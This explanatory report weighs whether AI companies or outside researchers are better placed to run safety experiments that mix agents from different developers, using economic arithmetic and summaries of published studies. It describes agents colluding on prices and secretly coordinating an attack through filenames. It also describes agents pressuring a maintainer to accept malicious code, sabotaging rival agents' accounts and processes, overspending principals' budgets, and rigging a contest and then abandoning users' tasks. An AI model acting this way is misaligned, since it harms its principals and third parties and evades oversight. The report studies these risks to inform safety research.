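# Who is best placed to run safety experiments on AI agents from different companies

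## Cross-developer experiments and the meaning of comparative advantage

AI agents are language models with tools, memory and a goal that act over many steps without a person approving each one. Some companies already use them to bargain. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) cites Walmart, which uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and the resale site Xianyu, where an agent called FishBargain haggles for individual sellers. When both sides use agents, different companies may well have trained their models. There is no agreement on who is best placed to study the safety of these interactions, the companies that train the models or outsiders who can put rivals' models into one experiment.

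Liang and Xu, of the University of Connecticut's business school, had AI agents negotiate with each other. In one set of negotiations, an agent running on Google's Gemini-3-Pro represented a buyer and one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 represented a seller. The seller could make a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer could resell it for $60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high, around 80 units, or low, around 40. The agents took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, along with written messages, and had ten rounds to agree. Without a deal, both sides got nothing. When demand was high, an order of 80 units cost $2,400 to make and brought in about $4,560 on average, leaving a surplus of about $2,160 that the agreed payment divided between the two sides. Across 240 negotiations covering both kinds of demand, the Gemini buyer took an average of 54% of the surplus.

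Such a bargain involves several parties. The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, in this case the buying or selling firm. The developer is the company that trained the model, here Google for one agent and OpenAI for the other. The deployer is whoever runs the agent. Walmart is both principal and deployer of its negotiating agents, whereas on Xianyu the site is the deployer and the seller is the principal. Usage varies a little, and *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, applies "principal" to each participating agent.

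A principal's instructions can be short. In the consumer bargaining experiments in *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the buyer's agent received the product's features and retail price, a budget, an order to get the lowest price it could, and advice not to reveal the budget unless it had to. The seller's agent also knew the wholesale cost. The agents did not always follow their instructions. Those running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, went over budget in nearly 12% of cases. Several models disclosed a generous budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the list price, a loss the principal would bear in a real market.

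Who can do the research also depends on whether a model is closed or open-weight. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro are closed, so anyone who wants to use them must go through the developer's service and accept its terms. Open-weight models, such as Qwen2.5-7B, have parameters that others can download, run on their own machines and modify. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year.

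### Why test agents together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) argues that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact, and that some dangers appear only when they do. An agent that faithfully serves its principal can still conflict with an agent that serves someone else, and errors that are tolerable in one agent can compound across a network.

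They name three types of failure. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to act together. Conflict happens when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have left some of them better off and none worse off. Collusion happens when agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for instance as sellers in a market.

To demonstrate miscoordination, they trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on a rule of pulling over to the left, which they attribute to India. Either rule works if everyone follows it. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Differences in training can therefore be enough to cause this type of failure even when all the models come from one developer.

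### Three designs that look alike

Researchers who report results for five companies' models may have done any of three quite different things.

Researchers can study models from several developers in three ways. They can test each model alone on the same task and compare the scores. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best-known agent benchmarks work this way. They can also build a separate group of agents on each model and compare the groups. In these same-model groups, agents interact only with copies of themselves. Or they can put agents from different developers in one mixed group. Only the mixed group is a cross-developer experiment, because it is the only design in which one developer's agent has to deal with another's.

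Many studies combine designs, which makes them easy to misread. Akkil and colleagues ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four of the towns each ran on one developer's model (Anthropic, xAI, Google or OpenAI), and the fifth mixed all four models, so only one of the five conditions was cross-developer. In 60 of the main games of the card game *Cattle Trade* (2026), four different language models played one another. The other 168 also had four players, but each tested a single language model against three conventional programs.

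A market can also mix models from a single developer. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the real belongings of 69 employees. Two of the four runs randomly assigned each employee's agent either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The two models did not do equally well. For example, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The experiment is informative about unequal agents, but every agent in it came from Anthropic.

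An experiment also isn't cross-developer if the second company's model only records the results. Liang and Xu used an OpenAI model to extract the final terms from transcripts, including those of two Qwen agents bargaining with each other. Those negotiations are still same-model because the OpenAI model took no part in the bargaining. Their cross-developer experiment is a separate block of 1,440 negotiations among the flagship models of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In a larger recent example, *Physics of Agents* (2026) used a group of 64 agents, half running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both halves had the same set of personas so that only the model differed.

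Results from a mixed group are hard to interpret on their own, though. If its agents leak a secret, they might also have leaked it in a same-model group or when working alone. Yang and colleagues call a failure "inherited" if it stays largely unchanged when the agents no longer interact, and they warn against treating it as evidence of a multi-agent effect. A good cross-developer experiment therefore needs the other two designs as controls, which adds to its cost. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) used all three designs and found more varied behaviour in mixed groups than in same-model ones, whereas *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that models from different companies share blind spots.

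### How much one developer covers with its own model

Suppose five developers each have one model. There are then 15 possible pairings of agents, 5 that use the same model twice and 10 that use two different models. A developer that uses only its own model covers 1 of the 15, and none of the 10 mixed pairings.

Larger groups differ in how many agents run on each model. A group of four might have two agents on one model and one each on two others, or all four on the same model. Each composition is a way of writing 4 as a sum of five whole numbers, one for each developer, with zeros allowed. If the four agents are placed in a row with four dividers separating one developer's agents from the next, the choice of which four of the eight places hold agents fixes the composition, so there are C(8,4) = 70 compositions. Five are same-model groups and 65 are mixed, and the single developer still covers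 one of the 70.

| Group size (five developers, one model each) | Compositions | Mixed | Covered by one developer's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 agents | 70 | 65 | 1 |
| 10 agents | 1,001 | 996 | 1 |

Assigning roles further increases the number of pairings to test. A Gemini buyer facing a GPT seller is a different test from a GPT buyer facing a Gemini seller, so five models give 25 ordered pairings. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) covers all 25 for its five models, using the same 600 product listings for each pairing. Two of the models came from Google and two from OpenAI, so 16 of the 25 pairings match models from different companies.

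Outside researchers also test only a small fraction of the possible groups. With four models and ten agents, as in the simulated towns of Akkil and colleagues, there are 286 possible compositions. Of these, 282 mix models, and the study ran one of those 282. An outside researcher can choose which mixed groups to run. A developer that uses only its own model can run just one of the 286 compositions, but it can also choose mixed groups if it obtains access to its rivals' models and their terms allow the work.

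The counts also weight every combination equally, which is surely wrong. Suppose agents meet in pairs at random. If each of five developers supplies a fifth of all agents, 80% of meetings are mixed, and any one developer's model meets itself in only 4% of them. If one developer supplies half of all agents, its model meets itself in a quarter of all meetings, and tests on that model alone are much more useful. Even then, half of its agents' meetings are with other developers' agents.

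### Comparative and absolute advantage

A developer might be better than any university at running experiments on groups of agents from different companies, yet not be the one who should run them, because it has more valuable things to do. In economics, a producer has an absolute advantage in a task if it can produce more than others with the same time and resources. It has a comparative advantage if it gives up less other work for each unit it produces.

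The principle goes back to David Ricardo's 1817 book on political economy. Boudreaux's *Comparative Advantage* explains it with two people on an island. In a month, Ann can gather 100 bunches of bananas or catch 200 fish, while Bob can gather 50 bunches or catch 50 fish. Ann is better at both, but she gives up only half a bunch of bananas for each fish she catches, while Bob gives up a whole bunch. For each bunch of bananas they gather, Ann gives up two fish and Bob gives up one. If Ann does more of the fishing and Bob more of the gathering, they end up with more food in total than if each splits their time evenly between the two.

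As an invented example, suppose a developer's safety team can produce either 10 results about its own model or 3 cross-developer results in a year. An outside team, with fewer people and less computing power, can produce either 2 single-model results or 1.5 cross-developer results. The developer's team can produce more of either kind. But for each cross-developer result, it gives up about 3.3 single-model results (10 ÷ 3), while the outside team gives up about 1.3 (2 ÷ 1.5). The outside team therefore has the comparative advantage in cross-developer work.

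Dividing the work by comparative advantage yields 1.5 more single-model results a year and the same number of cross-developer ones. If both teams split their year evenly, together they produce 6 single-model results and 2.25 cross-developer ones. If the outside team does only cross-developer work, it produces 1.5 of these results, and the developer can produce the other 0.75 in a quarter of its year. In the remaining three quarters, the developer produces 7.5 single-model results. The developer still does some cross-developer work because the outside team is too small to do it all.

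Everything depends on the developer's figure of 3, and there are reasons to think it could be much lower or much higher.

| Developer's cross-developer results per year | Cost of one to the developer, in single-model results | Cost of one to the outside team | Comparative advantage | Absolute advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 | 1.3 | Outside team | Developer |
| 1 | 10 | 1.3 | Outside team | Outside team |
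| 9 | 1.1 | 1.3 | Developer | Developer |

If contract terms and rivalry make it hard for a developer to test its competitors' models, its 3 cross-developer results a year might fall to 1. The outside team, at 1.5, would then be more productive at these experiments as well as having the comparative advantage. If the developer has much better data, such as records of how its agents behave in real use, the 3 might instead rise to 9. The developer would then give up 1.1 single-model results for each cross-developer result, compared with 1.3 for the outside team. The comparative advantage would pass to the developer, and the outside team would do better to spend its time on single-model work. With the other figures held fixed, the developer gains the comparative advantage only above 7.5 cross-developer results a year, which is five times the outside team's output.

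In this arithmetic, all results count equally. If outsiders work with weaker models, or in settings unlike those where agents actually operate, their 1.5 results may be less informative than 1.5 results from the developer.

It also leaves out payment. Ann catches more fish than she wants because Bob gives her bananas for them. An outside team rarely sells its findings to a developer, so it needs other funding. A developer that leaves experiments on mixed groups to outsiders benefits only if they run the experiments and publish what they find.

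## The case for outside researchers

In the invented example above, the outside team has the comparative advantage because the developer can produce only 3 cross-developer results a year. The case for outside researchers consists largely of reasons to expect a number that low or lower in practice. No single publication seems to make the whole case, and different people hold different parts of it, often for their own purposes. The full case has six premises.

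1. Real populations of agents are mixed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments on groups of Claude agents, then concedes that agents in the wild "presumably, won't all be Claudes".
2. Studying mixed populations takes several companies' models. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, point out that developers might have to work together to test whether their different systems interact safely.
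3. Contracts, rivalry and doubts about its neutrality hamper a developer that tries. Delaney and colleagues mention antitrust law, the cost of coordinating across organisations, and reluctance to discuss trade secrets with competitors. Supporters of outside research add that governments and the public may distrust a developer's own tests.
4. Outside researchers face fewer of these obstacles. AI Digest's *How the AI Village works* describes a running example, in which an outside group keeps more than 15 agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others in shared chat rooms.
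5. Outsiders' results serve every developer. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, call it a public good to model the losses that could hit many agents at once.
6. Developers leave the area underfunded. Trout and colleagues argue that no single firm has enough reason to pay for such work alone, and they expect that at most fifty people worldwide study multi-agent failures full time.

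Delaney and colleagues, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, come closest to making the full argument for outside researchers. They surveyed safety research at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and concluded that multi-agent safety might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, civil society, philanthropists or academia. But they deliberately did not consider whether any given institution is well placed to do the research, and the case for outsiders depends on that question.

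### How mixed agent populations are

Agents that belong to different organisations may run on the same company's model. Trout and colleagues give the example of a JP Morgan Chase agent dealing with a Goldman Sachs agent, and both banks could be using Claude. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is likewise a framework for agents that work across different organisations, which may or may not use models from different developers.

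Market shares give a rough idea of how often agents running on different companies' models would meet. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for about 80% of deployments. If the three had equal shares, many small developers split the rest, and agents met in random pairs, about 79% of meetings would be mixed. If one of the three had 50% and the other two had 15% each, the figure would be about 70%. But meetings are not random. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research proposals, says that most present-day cases are still teams of agents controlled by a single actor. Such a team may well run on one company's models, so the share of mixed meetings today is probably lower than these figures, though likely to rise.

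Each of the best-known incidents so far also involved agents from a single developer. Anderson discusses three in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. During a cybersecurity evaluation, a group of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face by leaving messages in the filenames of a compromised software repository. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, and used accounts that other agents had created. A hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents.

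In all three cases Anderson describes, the agents came from one developer, which could in principle have looked for the failure using only its own models. The incidents are good evidence that groups of agents need testing, but much weaker evidence that the groups must include agents from different developers. The lack of mixed groups among these cases may partly reflect where people are looking, since a developer can examine its own agents' records far more easily than a dispute between its agents and a rival's.

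A better reason to want several companies' models is that experiments on a single model can't show how different models behave together. Anthropic put three to eight Claude agents in a pricing game as competing sellers with the same wholesale costs. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic suggests that agents with the same model and similar instructions tend to make the same choices. No experiment on Claude alone can show whether a Claude seller, a GPT seller and a Gemini seller would settle on a common price as easily.

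Agents that run on the same model may go wrong together, so Anderson recommends monitoring them with a different model, ideally from a different family. To find the best monitor for its agents, a developer would have to try its rivals' models too.

### Rivalry, neutrality and the limits on outsiders

Delaney and colleagues think developers could still work together despite the obstacles. The law often lets companies cooperate where the public benefits, as when they set technical standards, and several leading developers already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body meant to help them cooperate on safety. Some cross-developer experiments also do not require joint work, because a developer can buy access to a rival's model where the terms allow it.

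Outside researchers can be neutral more easily than developers can. A developer that tests its own models has a motive to understate dangerous abilities, because they might bring regulation, and another to exaggerate them, because they impress customers and investors. In experiments that mix agents from different companies, a developer may also set up its competitors' agents less well than its own. If Anthropic ran a simulated market and reported that GPT agents cheated Claude agents more often than the reverse, OpenAI could reply that Anthropic's engineers knew how to write instructions for Claude and had set up the other agents badly. That objection might be wrong, but it would be reasonable to check. A university team could make the same mistake with the instructions, but it would have less to gain from the result.

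This concern applies mainly to results that compare companies. An experiment on whether agents pass on false information more readily in large groups than in small ones does not rank companies, so readers have little reason to care who ran it.

Outside researchers are not entirely independent either, because they depend on developers for access to closed models and sometimes for computing power or money. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports much of the research in this area, has two Google DeepMind scientists and Microsoft's chief scientific officer among its trustees, and an OpenAI researcher among its advisers. Google DeepMind also helps fund the foundation's 2026 call. None of this shows bias in the research, and people who understand multi-agent systems often work at these companies. Publishing the instructions, code and transcripts would probably do more for a study's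 credibility than where its researchers work, and developers can publish those too.

Outside researchers may be free to combine whichever models they like and still lack a good environment to test them in. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* argues that a shortage of realistic, reproducible test environments is holding back experiments on agents with different principals. Much existing work uses stylised games or simulated social settings. The foundation wants environments where frontier agents interact over long periods with realistic tools, memory and economic constraints, and where researchers can work out when the results should carry over to real deployments. Its *Out-of-Scope Topics* rules out simple auctions and repeated games unless applicants have a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents.

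The AI Village partly fills this gap. AI Digest adds each new frontier model from a leading provider and usually splits the agents into two rooms, one for the most capable model from each major developer and one for the rest. This shows that outsiders can assemble mixed groups and keep them running. But because the set of agents keeps changing and they all share one history, the project is better suited to noticing odd behaviour than to establishing its cause. That would take repeated runs and comparison groups in which every agent uses the same model.

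### How much weight the shared benefit can bear

In a 2026 essay, a supporter of outside research tried to weigh the reasons why outsiders might matter. The essay is about the AI safety community outside the leading developers and some other people trying to make AI go well, a much broader group than researchers who run experiments. The weights add up to 100%, and the author describes the exact numbers as mostly "vibes".

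The largest share, 44% over several entries, goes to dealing with developers that don't take reasonable precautions. Outsiders might give safety methods to the few concerned employees inside such a company, embarrass it by publicising its models' failures, or press governments to slow it down. Neutral third parties get 9%, and the potential for outsiders' research to serve every developer gets 1%.

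The two reasons closest to the argument for cross-developer work make up a tenth of the total weight. The argument could still hold, because the weights describe how much each reason adds to the importance of outsiders across all the work they might do, and a reason that is minor overall can be decisive for one kind of experiment. The essay doesn't discuss experiments on mixed groups of agents. A reader persuaded by it has mostly accepted that careless companies need outside pressure, and would need further reasons to spend outsiders' time and money on such experiments.

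Neutrality has nine times the weight of usefulness to all developers, so the argument should probably rest mainly on neutrality. The essay concerns tasks such as auditing models, assessing risks and verifying developers' claims for a government that has decided to take a serious part in AI safety. A cross-developer experiment is similar to these tasks if a regulator might use it to decide whose agents may trade with whom, while an exploratory study of how agents negotiate is less similar.

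The author guesses that research done inside a developer loses about 20% of its value because it is harder to spread to other companies. Companies worry about helping competitors, and their staff may be less interested in methods invented elsewhere. But the author notes that developers often share safety research, which helps them hire. For instance, Anthropic published its August 2026 experiments, and any rival can learn from them.

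If everything a developer does lost 20% of its value, comparative advantage would not change. In the invented example, the developer's 10 single-model results would count as 8 and its 3 cross-developer results as 2.4, so the developer would still give up about 3.3 single-model results for each cross-developer one. The outside team would still give up 1.3 single-model results for each cross-developer one.

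The loss affects comparative advantage only if it falls more heavily on cross-developer results, which is plausible. A finding about how Claude behaves is useful mainly to Anthropic, but a finding about how Claude and Gemini behave together is also useful to Google, which can't benefit unless it hears about it. If only the cross-developer results lose 20%, the developer gives up about 4.2 single-model results for each one instead of 3.3, and the outside team's comparative advantage grows.

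This adjustment could change who should do the work when the comparison is close. The developer had a narrow comparative advantage when it could produce 9 cross-developer results a year. After a 20% reduction, those 9 count as 7.2, so producing the equivalent of one full result means giving up about 1.4 single-model results, slightly more than the outside team's 1.3. With a larger gap in either direction, the adjustment wouldn't change who should do the work. The same author thinks developers' staff are far more productive than outsiders at reducing the risks from their own company's models, which affects the other side of the comparison.

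### What developers and experts recommend

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, published in 2025, collects ideas from the company's Alignment Science team for the wider research community to work on. One is "learned governance for multi-agent alignment". The expectation is that powerful AI will arrive as many interacting instances of "(possibly different) AIs", which could fail through poor coordination even if each one had good values. Rules on what agents may do, or rewards for considerate behaviour, might prevent this, and it might be possible to learn such rules by observing how groups of agents go wrong. Anthropic suggests studying the problem with both game theory and experiments.

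Near the start of the list, the team says it would like to see progress on many of the directions but lacks the capacity to invest in them itself. This may not be an invitation for outsiders to take over cross-developer experiments, because the team doesn't specify which directions it means, and the item on governance never mentions combining models from rival companies. A lack of capacity also doesn't imply that outsiders would do the work better, since a team can be short of staff for work it would do very well.

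Respondents to *Expert Survey* (2025) rated 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security for importance and tractability. Every area on multi-agent interactions ranked in the top 30, with metrics and evaluations for multi-agent systems seventh and multi-agent security eighth. These ratings are a reason to do more of this work, but they aren't evidence about who should do it.

### Whether neglect by developers favours outsiders

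The best-documented evidence that AI companies neglect multi-agent safety is now two years old. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They classed 31 as work on making better use of human feedback, 19 as studies of models' internal workings, and none as work on multi-agent safety. They explain that this overstates the neglect. Google DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and its staff had helped build Melting Pot, a set of tests of cooperation among agents. The search left out these papers for reasons such as the wording of a title or the employer of the first author.

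Their explanation is that when a single agent fails, everyone can see which company trained it, but when several agents fail together, it may be unclear whom to blame. Each developer therefore risks less damage to its reputation, and governments find it harder to write rules. However, customers will want agents that work well with others, which gives developers a commercial reason to study at least some of these interactions.

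By 2026 the commercial reason, or perhaps the accidents, had begun to lead developers to do more on multi-agent safety. Besides the pricing game, Anthropic ran an experiment in which three Claude agents had conflicting orders to rewrite the same program in different languages. Each run lasted four hours, and there were 120 runs for each model tested. Agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed their rivals' processes, although with the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a joint fund of up to $10 million for researchers elsewhere. Routine testing has changed less. Anderson finds almost no multi-agent tests in system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models. The exceptions are some basic tests for Anthropic's Opus 5 and a simulated contest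 between vending businesses. Anthropic's August experiments used only Claude models, so research on how different developers' agents interact is probably even more neglected than multi-agent safety as a whole.

Outsiders have neglected multi-agent risks too. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, a critic accused both OpenAI and the wider AI safety community of fixating on single agents. The critic said that OpenAI failed to monitor for known multi-agent risks even after it had noticed its agents coordinating and shut them down once, and that the outside community then discussed the incident mainly as a warning that a single model or agent might take over. The critic blamed habits of thought that go back to early writing on superintelligence, and said that multi-agent work rarely reaches the front pages of the field's two main online forums. Much of this is one person's impression,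 and the critic conceded that several outside analyses did describe the attack as a failure of many agents acting together.

Academic researchers have also published little on multi-agent safety. An automated classification of papers accepted at the three largest machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026 identified 2,328 on AI safety. Of these, 45, or just under 2%, were mainly about multi-agent safety, compared with 657 on interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. Researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic appeared as authors on at most roughly a tenth of the safety papers. The people who wrote the rest were free to study groups of agents, but nearly all of them chose other topics.

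Neglect by developers is not enough to show that outsiders are better placed to run these experiments, because it does not identify which outsiders. Trout and colleagues start from much the same neglect and conclude that insurers are uniquely well motivated to fill the gap, because a failure that spreads through many agents would produce many claims at once. They group academics with developers, as people who already contribute what their incentives and resources allow. The lead author works for a company that insures AI agents and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is no worse than the same argument made for universities.

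Neglect affects the value of the next result. Suppose cross-developer results are so scarce that one more is worth five single-model results. In the original example, the outside team gives up 1.3 single-model results to produce one and the developer gives up 3.3, so both should be producing them. Once there are enough that one more is worth only two single-model results, the developer should stop and the outside team should carry on. Neglect is a reason to expand the work, and extreme neglect is a reason for developers to join in. The order in which the teams should take it up still depends on how much each gives up.

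The neglect of this work favours outside researchers only if its cause makes the work harder for developers than for everyone else, as restrictive contracts or a lack of trust between rivals would. Other causes have more support in these sources. If developers hold back because nobody will blame them for a failure, they may still be able to do the experiments, and a legal duty or a grant could persuade them to. A shortage of realistic test environments holds back outsiders at least as much as developers, and both groups seem to have a habit of thinking about one agent at a time. Delaney and colleagues discuss the obstacles to testing rivals' systems together in a single footnote, half of which describes ways around them.

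## The case for the developers

Supporters of the developers point to advantages that only a developer has. A developer can see how people use its agents and which failures occur in practice, and it can test models before releasing them. Its staff designed the training that taught the agents to work together, and they can run hundreds of agents at once. When an experiment exposes a fault, they can change the model, whereas an outside researcher can only report the fault and hope that somebody acts on it.

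People who favour the developers can accept that agents from different companies will meet and that some dangers will depend on which agents are combined. Their strongest argument is that outsiders who put five companies' models in an invented market have to guess which situations matter, while a developer that already knows can buy access to the models it lacks. In summer 2026, Anthropic ran simulations that looked for harmful behaviour by autonomous agents, using its own models and others from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Testing a rival's model is a smaller step than putting it in a group with Claude, but a developer needs much the same access for both.

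### How much more productive insiders are

The 2026 essay on outsiders mostly supports outside work, but it guesses that staff at a developer that takes safety seriously are 3 to 100 times more productive than outsiders at reducing the risks from their own company's models. It concludes that people who want to reduce such a company's risks should probably join it. The range isn't based on measurements, but there are good reasons to expect a gap. Staff know which safety techniques exist and which ones the company already uses. They have unpublished data on those techniques and more computing power to study them. They also decide which techniques the company adopts and have the model access needed to implement them.

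The author expects insiders' advantage to grow. Outsiders' impact might fall from about 200% of the leading developer's today to 50% in the most critical period. One reason is that insiders probably have better models, which help most with tasks AI can do well, such as coding and running experiments. Cross-developer experiments consist largely of such tasks, so a developer with a strong unreleased model could perhaps set up, run and analyse many more experiments than a university team.

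Most of the other advantages weaken when a risk comes from interactions between different companies' agents. Anthropic's staff know how Anthropic trained Claude to treat other agents, but they don't know what Google taught Gemini, have no unpublished data on it, and can't adopt a fix on Google's behalf. When Claude and Gemini agents fail together, Anthropic's staff are still better informed than a university team, which is outside both companies, but their advantage is smaller than when Claude fails alone.

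A large lead in single-model work can weaken the case for developers running cross-developer experiments. In the invented example, the developer is five times as productive as the outside team on single-model work, so it has a comparative advantage in cross-developer work only if it is more than five times as productive there too.

The essay's range can replace that factor of five if reducing risks roughly tracks producing results. The outside team still produces 1.5 cross-developer results a year. If insiders are 3 times as productive on their own model, the developer needs more than 4.5 cross-developer results a year to gain the comparative advantage. If they are 100 times as productive, it needs more than 150. The threshold rises because a company gives up more safety work on its own model when it moves more productive staff to anything else.

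To establish a comparative advantage, then, supporters of the developers need to show that inside knowledge helps even more with mixed groups than with a single model. They could argue that researchers can often invent realistic tasks for a single agent, but find it harder to imagine how agents will interact. Records of real use would then be worth more for research on interactions. This is plausible, but the essay's estimate covers only a company's own risks, so it doesn't support the argument.

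### Computing power and private efficiency gains

In *The need for multi-agent experiments*, Soto (2024) called for large experiments that approximate how a whole society might use AI agents. These could test, for example, whether everyone does better when agents can make more credible promises, given that agents make mistakes. They could also test which small changes to a model do the most good when every agent has them, and which still help when only a minority do.

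Computing power limits this work because a society of agents can start out in a vast number of ways. Each experiment follows one starting point, so researchers can sample only a few and have to extrapolate to the rest. Developers already try to make their models run on less computing power, for instance by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Soto argues that if such gains stay private, developers will be the best placed to run these experiments, or the only ones able to. If the gains become public, outsiders can run larger experiments too, but more and faster agents will also enter the real world, making the system they are studying more complicated. Soto is unsure how the two effects balance.

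In a middle case, a developer keeps its methods secret but passes on some of the savings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). The new models cost less than the previous versions and produce output up to 30% faster. Outside researchers benefit without knowing how Anthropic achieved this.

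The largest experiments would still strain an outsider's budget. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes two Anthropic projects in which groups of agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The first took dozens of agents 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens. At Fable 5.2's price, the output alone would cost around $240,000. The second took 1,000 agents 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens, which would cost about $80,000. A well-funded nonprofit could pay for one such run, but a proper experiment needs repeated runs and comparison groups.

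Most experiments on groups of agents are much smaller. Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, described below, used 45 agents and 27 million tokens. If these were all output tokens, they would cost about $1,100 at Fable 5.2's price. Any input tokens would add to that, perhaps by a lot, since agents read far more than they write in some tasks. Many university teams could still afford an experiment of that size.

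A developer's cost advantage also shrinks when the group of agents includes other companies' models. Suppose, for illustration, that running a model costs its developer half of what customers pay. If every agent runs on the developer's own model, the developer spends half as much as an outside team. If the agents are split equally among its own model and those of four other developers, it pays full price for four-fifths of them and spends 90% as much as the outside team.

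Experience with large groups of agents may be harder to get than computing time. When Anthropic ran agents on a shared machine, the machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, and more than half of the 100-agent runs stopped or restarted because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. For the run with 1,000 agents, the company gave each agent its own virtual machine and connected the agents through a shared database, where they claimed tasks and left notes. It also cut the agents off from the internet and used a classifier to check every command before it ran.

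Some of this experience came from a university. In the first Fermat project, early attempts failed because agents lost track of each other's work. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng designed with collaborators at Columbia University. Peng now works at Anthropic. Developers can hire people who know how to coordinate agents, which helps those developers and leaves fewer such people to run experiments elsewhere.

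### Anthropic's experiments on groups of Claude agents

Anthropic's August 2026 study is the best example of what a developer can do with its own models. In one experiment, three Claude agents had orders to rewrite the same program in three different languages. Anthropic designed this test after observing similar behaviour in real use. An outsider could have thought of the same test, but would have had no particular reason to choose it over hundreds of others. Soto points out that monitoring real deployments yields a lot of data but gives researchers little control over the conditions. A developer can notice a problem in deployment and then recreate it in a controlled experiment.

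None of the three agents knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the others' work. Anthropic sorted each model's runs by outcome: force, when one agent locked the others out; passivity, when all but one gave up; truce, when they all agreed to a settlement; or no resolution. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a resolution, while 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

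That 98% probably makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. The figure covers only how each run ended, and in some runs a Mythos 5 agent shut the others out and later reversed this. The truces weren't always good for the users. In several runs, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the programming languages. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for. In many other truces, the agents explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in, which seems a better outcome.

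Every run used three copies of the same model, so the 98% figure covers only Mythos 5 agents interacting with each other. A Mythos 5 agent might not reach a truce with two agents that keep escalating. Anthropic could have tested this without a rival's model by running Mythos 5 with Opus 4.6.

#### Differences between generations of models

Several of the experiments gave very different results for older and newer models. In one, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. They changed the shared code by submitting pull requests, which are proposed changes that the group has to merge. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they closed few of them, and the changes often conflicted. Groups running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents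 shared files and still merged most of their changes.

Anthropic also varied the instructions. It told some groups only to form teams, gave others a list of roles such as programming and play testing, and in others made one agent chief executive. This made little difference. All the games were bad, with incomprehensible interfaces and a pace no human could follow, so the share of merged changes measures how smoothly the agents worked but is a poor guide to the quality of their work.

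The gap between models was larger still in the hidden-profile task, a test that psychologists also use on people. Four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all had favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, and together these favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Across 400 groups per model, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other Claude models.

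Mythos 5 also did best in a test with unreliable sources. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four scripted sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Anthropic warns against treating this test and the hidden-profile task as one problem. An agent that trusts others less will do better against a liar, but may ignore the one colleague who has the decisive fact.

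The search for software vulnerabilities gives another reason to want the strongest model. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and identical instructions to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. The group running Mythos Preview found 266, and the group running Opus 4.8 found 41.

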